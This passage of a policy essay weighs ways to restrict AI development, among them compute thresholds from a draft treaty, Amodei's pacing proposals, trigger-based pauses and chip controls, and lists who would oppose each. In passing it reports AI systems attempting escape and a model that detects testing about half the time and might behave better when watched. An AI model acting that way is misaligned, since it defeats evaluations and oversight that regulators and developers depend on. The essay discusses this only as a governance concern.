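The argument's fourth premise leaves out public attention. Having more defenders makes a technology harder to ban if everything else is equal, but AI also gets far more public attention than gain-of-function research ever did. Wiblin, who advocates AI safety rules, writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that four in five Americans want the government to keep such rules even if they slow development. Almost 80 per cent of Republicans gave the same answer. If Enns is right that public opinion predicts policy about as well as interest groups do, a cause's popularity can partly offset a strong lobby against it.

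Public attention to a technology and the number of its defenders also tend to grow together. AI has so many defenders because so many people use it and invest in it, and for the same reason, many people worry about their jobs, their electricity bills or their children. Gain-of-function research had few defenders, but most voters had no reason to think about it. We therefore cannot tell from these two cases whether AI's extra defenders matter more than the extra attention. To find out, we would need to compare a technology that has strong defenders and little public attention with one that has the reverse, and even those would differ in other ways.

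I can't predict the odds of a full ban better than anyone else, but for weaker restrictions the comparison with gain-of-function research is less discouraging than Soares suggests. Supporting safety rules is very different from supporting a halt, and AI companies will still be lobbying after voters have lost interest. Further incidents could keep the public interested, as earlier ones did several times between July and September 2026, or they could have the opposite effect. *If Anyone Builds It* predicts that people will get used to AI systems trying to escape and will see each new attempt as old news.

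## Which designs would face less opposition, and what would they give up?

Campaigners can choose who would lose from the restriction they propose, though not when the next AI incident will happen or how long voters will care about it. They could exempt existing models, delay the restriction until a warning sign appears, compensate the people who lose, or regulate a few suppliers instead of thousands of companies. Each choice gives some people less reason to object, usually by making the restriction weaker, slower or more expensive.

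### Limits on training that spare existing models

A limit on training could let people keep the models they already use, so most users would have little reason to fight it. Training is the computation that sets a model's internal numbers, and most of it happens before customers see the product. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) points out that many people who hear "slow down AI" imagine somebody switching off ChatGPT, so supporters may have to explain that existing models could stay available.

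The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Soares ran when he wrote about warning shots, published a detailed proposal of this kind in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty that the United States and China would lead. The treaty measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication.

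| Size of training run | Rule in the draft agreement |
|---|---|
| **Up to 10²² FLOP** | No approval needed |
| **10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP** | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it, and developers may use only listed methods |
| **Above 10²⁴ FLOP** | Prohibited |
| **More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model** | Prohibited |

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do. But nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, while inspectors can count the computing operations used in training.

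The limits would come closer to banning all new general models than to halting development at today's frontier. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Developers could make only modest updates to the models they already sell, and could not build replacements on the same scale. Users would keep their current tools, but these would become outdated. Scher and colleagues accept that the limits would hurt industry and financial markets.

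A fixed threshold also gets weaker as training becomes more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. Suppose a model with some dangerous ability would take 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, a hundred times the limit. After *n* years of progress at that rate, it would take 10²⁶ ÷ 3ⁿ:

| Years from now | FLOP needed for the same ability |
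|---|---|
| **0** | 10²⁶ |
| **2** | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| **4** | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| **5** | 4.1 × 10²³ |

The model would drop below the prohibited level early in the fifth year. After a little over eight years, it would need less than 10²² FLOP, so it would not require approval. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, can do that much computation in about a week.

Governments could cut the threshold by two-thirds every year to keep up, but inspectors would then have to monitor ever smaller businesses and eventually home computers. Progress also comes in jumps. One estimate in the paper is that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, or roughly two years of ordinary progress.

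The draft therefore also bans research into better ways of training general AI. Scher and colleagues call such bans "normally a bad idea" but consider this one unavoidable. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the research, which makes the ban easier to enforce. But this small group would have a great deal to lose, as the virologists did, and its employers are richer. Most users would have little reason to oppose this design, but scientists would, as would anyone who objects to governments forbidding the study of algorithms.

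### The same rules for every rival

A developer may resist a rule less if its competitors must obey it too. Rodriguez reports that in 2025 OpenAI said it might relax the requirements in its safety framework if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protections. A law that bound both companies would remove that justification for relaxing them.

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute released in October 2025, calls for a ban that would apply equally to every developer and country. It would prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 134,000 people have signed, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025), and Susan Rice, who was President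 Obama's national security adviser (Hardin, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, 2026).

Such different people could agree partly because the statement is only a sentence long. It gives no threshold, penalty or regulator, so nobody who signed had to decide which research would stop. Similarly, nearly every senator opposed cloning babies, but they could not agree on the wording of a ban.

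Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, goes into more detail but asks for less. He proposed three steps in September:

1. Developers give outside evaluators lasting access to the company, much like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast they advance, with help from their governments.
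3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China.

He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind soon expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

The companies cannot do all of this by themselves without legal risk, because competitors who agree to produce less may break antitrust law. An article in Lawfare argues that a coordinated pause may be the industry's most valuable safety measure, and also the kind of cooperation most likely to cause antitrust trouble. Amodei wants an antitrust waiver. A law ordering every company to slow down would avoid the problem, since the companies would be obeying the government rather than making a deal with each other.

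Rules that apply equally to all companies can still favour some of them. Suppose the leading developer's models score 100 on some measure of ability, a rival's score 80, and both improve by 20 points a year. A cap at 100 would let the rival catch up within a year. A limit that halved everyone's rate of progress would keep the leader 20 points ahead. Leaders should therefore prefer limits on speed to caps on ability, and companies just behind them should prefer caps.

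Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was beating OpenAI and preparing to go public when the essay appeared, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* goes further, arguing that the plan would protect Anthropic from new companies that cannot afford to follow the rules and from open models, which anyone can download and run.

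The same article reports that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. If a law required evaluation on that scale, each developer would pay $200 million a year. That is about 0.3 per cent of Anthropic's revenue, but 80 per cent of the revenue of a challenger that takes in $250 million.

Amodei would exempt smaller companies. On November 30, Amodei (2026) set out principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. They would apply only to frontier developers, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. That would protect a start-up with ten employees, but it would do less for a company about to reach the frontier, which would take on the full cost of complying just as it became a real competitor. Lawmakers could reduce that problem by charging developers for evaluation in proportion to their revenue.

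A design mild enough for developers to accept may also disappoint the people who would campaign for it. Representative Casar repeated his call for a ban after the second essay, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The blogger Zvi, who writes about AI risk, calls even the best safety standards Anthropic is aiming for "woefully inadequate" (*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

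### Restrictions that wait for a trigger

A conditional restriction takes effect only after a specified event, such as a model passing a test of dangerous ability. It can win support from people who disagree about how likely that event is. Suppose a pause would lose a company $10 billion, but the company sees only a 10 per cent chance that any model will pass the test. Its expected loss from the rule is $1 billion. A campaigner who puts the chance at 90 per cent thinks the same rule will probably lead to a pause, so both have reason to support it.

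According to Fortune, more than 1,200 AI company employees, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, took this approach in an open letter in July 2026. They asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI down if that ever became necessary. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan support preparing now for a slowdown that may never be needed, because they think slowing AI would itself have serious drawbacks.

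*Coordinated Pausing*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes how a trigger might work. Developers test their models for dangerous abilities, and if one model fails, its developer and the others pause. The paper gives four versions:

- Each developer pauses voluntarily, under public pressure.
- Developers agree among themselves to pause under certain conditions.
- One auditor tests the models of several developers, who all pause if any model fails.
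- The law requires both the tests and the pause.

According to Diario TI, Amodei's second essay proposes a law that would let regulators block the training or release of models that passed certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety. He prefers this to limits on computing, but doesn't say what the levels should be.

People will dispute the measurement. In November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, speaking for themselves, questioned the finding, pointing out that Anthropic had removed a lot of data from the public version and that its spending on computing had grown even faster than its models' abilities. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by an OpenAI employee also writing personally, describes the argument.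 METR's report had no legal consequences. If such a finding could stop a company with $65 billion in revenue from training models, the company would hire its own experts and probably go to court.

The models may also distort the measurement. According to Rodriguez, GPT-6 Astra could detect about half the time that it was being tested. A model that behaves better when it detects a test might never set off the trigger.

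Regulators also depend on developers for much of what they know. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) argues that those best placed to learn about a technology's harms often disagree with regulators about how far to develop it, so they have little incentive to report honestly. The paper finds that the rule with the best worst-case outcome is a fixed tax on risky research plus a hard limit on experimentation. Developers would find this rule much harder to manipulate, but they would have to pay from the start, so it would lose the support that a distant trigger attracts.

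Waiting also lets opposition grow, because each year AI gains customers, investors and data centres, as Collingridge would have predicted. Scher and colleagues add that once somebody has trained a dangerous model, governments must control how people use it as well as what developers train. A restriction that would have affected a few developers could then affect millions of users.

Amodei also sees a drawback to stopping too early. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argues that a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour, whereas today's are "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He thinks an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. Both arguments are reasonable. The most useful time to study dangerous AI is probably just before it becomes dangerous, when developers will also have the most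 to lose by stopping.

A restriction could also take effect only once rival countries agree to it. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might last only six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, so the United States has good reason to insist that China stop too. But either country could then block the restriction by doing nothing.

The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a model of a two-country race with four possible outcomes. Both countries may pause, both may race, the leader may pause while the other races ahead, or both may want to pause but each fears the other will cheat. A promise to pause only if the other country does helps most in the last case, because each side can commit without going first. But if one country simply wants to win, the restriction never takes effect.

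Each country must also be able to check what the other is doing. The 1963 nuclear test ban treaty did not cover underground explosions because other countries could not reliably detect them. According to the article, a data centre training a more powerful model looks, from the outside, exactly like one answering everyday questions.

### Compensation, delays and exemptions

The draft AI agreement contains versions of the payments, long deadlines and exemptions that made the Montreal Protocol easier to accept. Scher and colleagues suggest that the American government could take over AI chips under its power to acquire private property for public purposes, which requires paying the owners.

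The government might be able to afford to buy the chips. At 2025 prices, an H100 costs about $31,000, so a million of them would cost about $31 billion. Compensating Nvidia's shareholders would cost far more. If the company's value fell by a quarter, they would lose $1.5 trillion, roughly a fifth of what the federal government spends in a year. American courts usually don't require compensation when a rule only lowers the value of property, so the government could refuse to pay, but then the shareholders would still have a reason to oppose the rule.

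Compensation can also encourage the activity it is meant to end. A company that expects the government to buy its chips risks less by ordering more of them. And many voters would dislike paying some of the world's richest companies to stop doing something dangerous.

Delaying the limits costs taxpayers less. The draft gives owners 120 days to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into a facility that inspectors can visit. It also describes a slower version that starts with transparency measures and builds up to the full limits. If a company expects its chips to last five years, a five-year delay would protect most of its investment in hardware.

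If each unit of computation became three times as effective every year, it would be 243 times as effective after five years. Chemical companies used the years before the CFC ban to develop substitutes, but AI companies might use a similar delay to build the systems that the law would soon prohibit.

Amodei proposes a shorter delay at a different stage. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, and a regulator could extend the period (Diario TI). The rule targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. It would cost far less than a halt because it does not by itself stop the developer from selling the model. Anthropic has also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, though it calls its voluntary measures experiments rather than permanent commitments.

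The waiting period's exemption for safety work would be hard to enforce. Safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training models on people's judgements of their answers. It made chatbots better at following instructions and much easier to sell. A company that used its newest model to make a successor more reliable could often describe this work as either safety or product development.

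The draft agreement allows exemptions for activities such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology, including training above 10²⁴ FLOP if officials supervise it. This would give car makers and hospitals less reason to object. But a medical model that reads research papers and talks to patients needs broad abilities, so a developer could train a fairly general model and call it medical. The main advantage of a compute threshold is that inspectors can count operations instead of judging what a model is for, and each exemption would reduce that advantage.

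### Control at the chip makers and data centres

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, and few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's supply. Governments could therefore limit AI by tracking chips from the factory to the data centre, which involves far fewer parties than watching every developer and researcher.

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, officials would locate existing chips, record new ones and inspect how their owners used them. Someone with a gaming computer would be well below the limit of 16 H100s, but a university with a moderately large research cluster would exceed it, as would many ordinary businesses that rent out computing.

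Olson's theory explains the weakness of this design. Because each of the few suppliers has a very large stake, they are easy to regulate but also easy to organise. If a restriction cut Nvidia's sales by 10 per cent, the company would lose about $38 billion a year in sales at its recent rate. That is almost 300 times the amount spent on AI lobbying in 2025, so Nvidia could afford to fight the restriction alone.

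Supporters might win over some suppliers. Scher and colleagues want chips with tamper-resistant mechanisms that can show whether the chips are being used for training, which would allow fewer inspections. If governments required such chips, data centres might have to replace their old ones, and chip makers would profit. DuPont had a similar reason to support a ban on CFCs. But chip makers would still lose orders for frontier training, so replacement sales would have to be very large to make up for the loss.

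Taiwan would also have a lot at stake. Scher and colleagues point out that it already accepts nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency, although it isn't a party to the main nuclear treaty. An agreement on chips would be harder to accept, because China claims Taiwan as its territory and Taiwan's government would have good reason to distrust a deal that gave Beijing a veto over its most important industry.

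### Adopting AI one sector at a time

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman studied how fast a society should adopt a technology that is very productive but might cause a disaster. In their model, every sector of the economy begins with an old, safe technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster. If it does, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back, and the harm grows with the technology's power.

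Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, show that a sector should switch when

αQₙ − Qₒ > μλη × [Qₒ ÷ (ρ − gₒ) + (δ − α)Qₙ ÷ (ρ − gₙ)].

Qₒ and Qₙ are the quality of the old and new technologies, gₒ and gₙ are their growth rates, and α is how well the new one suits the sector. The left side is the immediate gain from switching. On the right, μ is the current belief that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector could not switch back. The bracket is the value today, discounted at rate ρ, of everything the sector would then lose, including damages δ.

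Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely. In the paper's example, society starts out believing there is a 20 per cent chance of a disaster, which would take 20 years on average to arrive. If none has happened, that estimate falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years and 3 per cent after 40. The safest sectors therefore switch first and the most dangerous last.

They assume that the old technology grows by 2 per cent a year. If the new one grows by 2.6 per cent, every sector has switched after about 40 years. If it grows by 3.8 per cent, the switch takes almost 60. With the same numbers, the formula implies that the safest sectors would start after about 18 years in the slower case and nine in the faster one. Adoption of a more powerful technology should therefore start earlier but finish later. The technology brings larger gains, but a disaster also does more damage, and a delay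 loses only a small part of the very large long-term benefits. If the possible damage is small, faster growth instead justifies faster adoption.

In this model, private companies adopt the new technology too early because they ignore some of the harm to other people. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use, or banning it in the most dangerous sectors until the risk looks low enough, while leaving other sectors free to use it. A ban limited to a few sectors wouldn't restrict most users, so they would have no reason to oppose it.

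However, this design controls where people use AI and does not stop a developer from building a more dangerous model. The Hugging Face breach involved a model OpenAI had not released, so a rule about hospitals or banks would not have prevented it.

The results also depend on the assumptions. In the main model, society learns about the danger at the same rate no matter how little it uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use might teach people how to use AI safely, which would be a reason to start sooner in some places. The model has no foreign rivals, and its figures of 40 and 60 years come from numbers they chose for illustration. The model therefore gives more support to the idea that gradual adoption can make sense than to any particular length of delay.

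### Critics who think any limit would do harm

Some people would oppose all these designs because they think delay would do more harm than it prevented. President Trump, who sees AI as a race, also rejects a slowdown. *Iron Makes Iron* argues that fear of recursive self-improvement could lead to rules that stop progress in fields such as biomedicine and ignore the effects on economic growth and national security. Even Amodei, who wants a slower pace, calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" in Part 2 of his essay, partly because authoritarian governments might build powerful AI first.

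The disagreement over a pause depends partly on what researchers would do with the extra time. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10 per cent. If researchers use a year's delay to reduce that chance to 8 per cent, then in 50 such cases the delay would prevent one catastrophe on average. If they learn nothing, the chance stays at 10 per cent and everyone waits a year longer for the benefits. A critic can therefore take the danger seriously and still oppose a pause if they doubt that researchers would use it well.

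Some of these critics accept one limit. *Iron Makes Iron*, written by an OpenAI employee, supports laws to keep humans in practical control of AI development, and Amodei wants to prevent AI from building its successors without human involvement. A rule against fully automated development would be a small burden on companies while people still direct the work. But it would leave most of today's development untouched, and regulators would have to decide how much a person must do to count as being in charge.

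The table shows who would probably still oppose each design.

| Design | Less reason to oppose it | Would still oppose it |
|---|---|---|
| **Limit on training compute** | Most users of existing models | Leading developers, investors, chip makers, and AI researchers if the limit covers research |
| **Same rules for every rival** | Developers who fear slowing down alone | New challengers, developers of open models, and campaigners who want a full ban |
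| **Restriction with a trigger** | Developers who expect it never to apply | Campaigners who think it will come too late, and later any company that reaches the trigger |
| **Compensation, delays and exemptions** | Owners of chips and data centres, hospitals and car makers | Taxpayers, companies just outside an exemption, and people who want to stop AI soon |
| **Control of chips and data centres** | Software companies and small users | Nvidia, TSMC, cloud companies, universities with large clusters, and probably Taiwan |
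| **Adoption by sector** | Users in low-risk sectors | Companies in restricted sectors, and people who fear the models themselves |
| **Ban on fully automated development** | Developers whose staff still direct the work | Developers close to full automation, and campaigners who consider it too weak |
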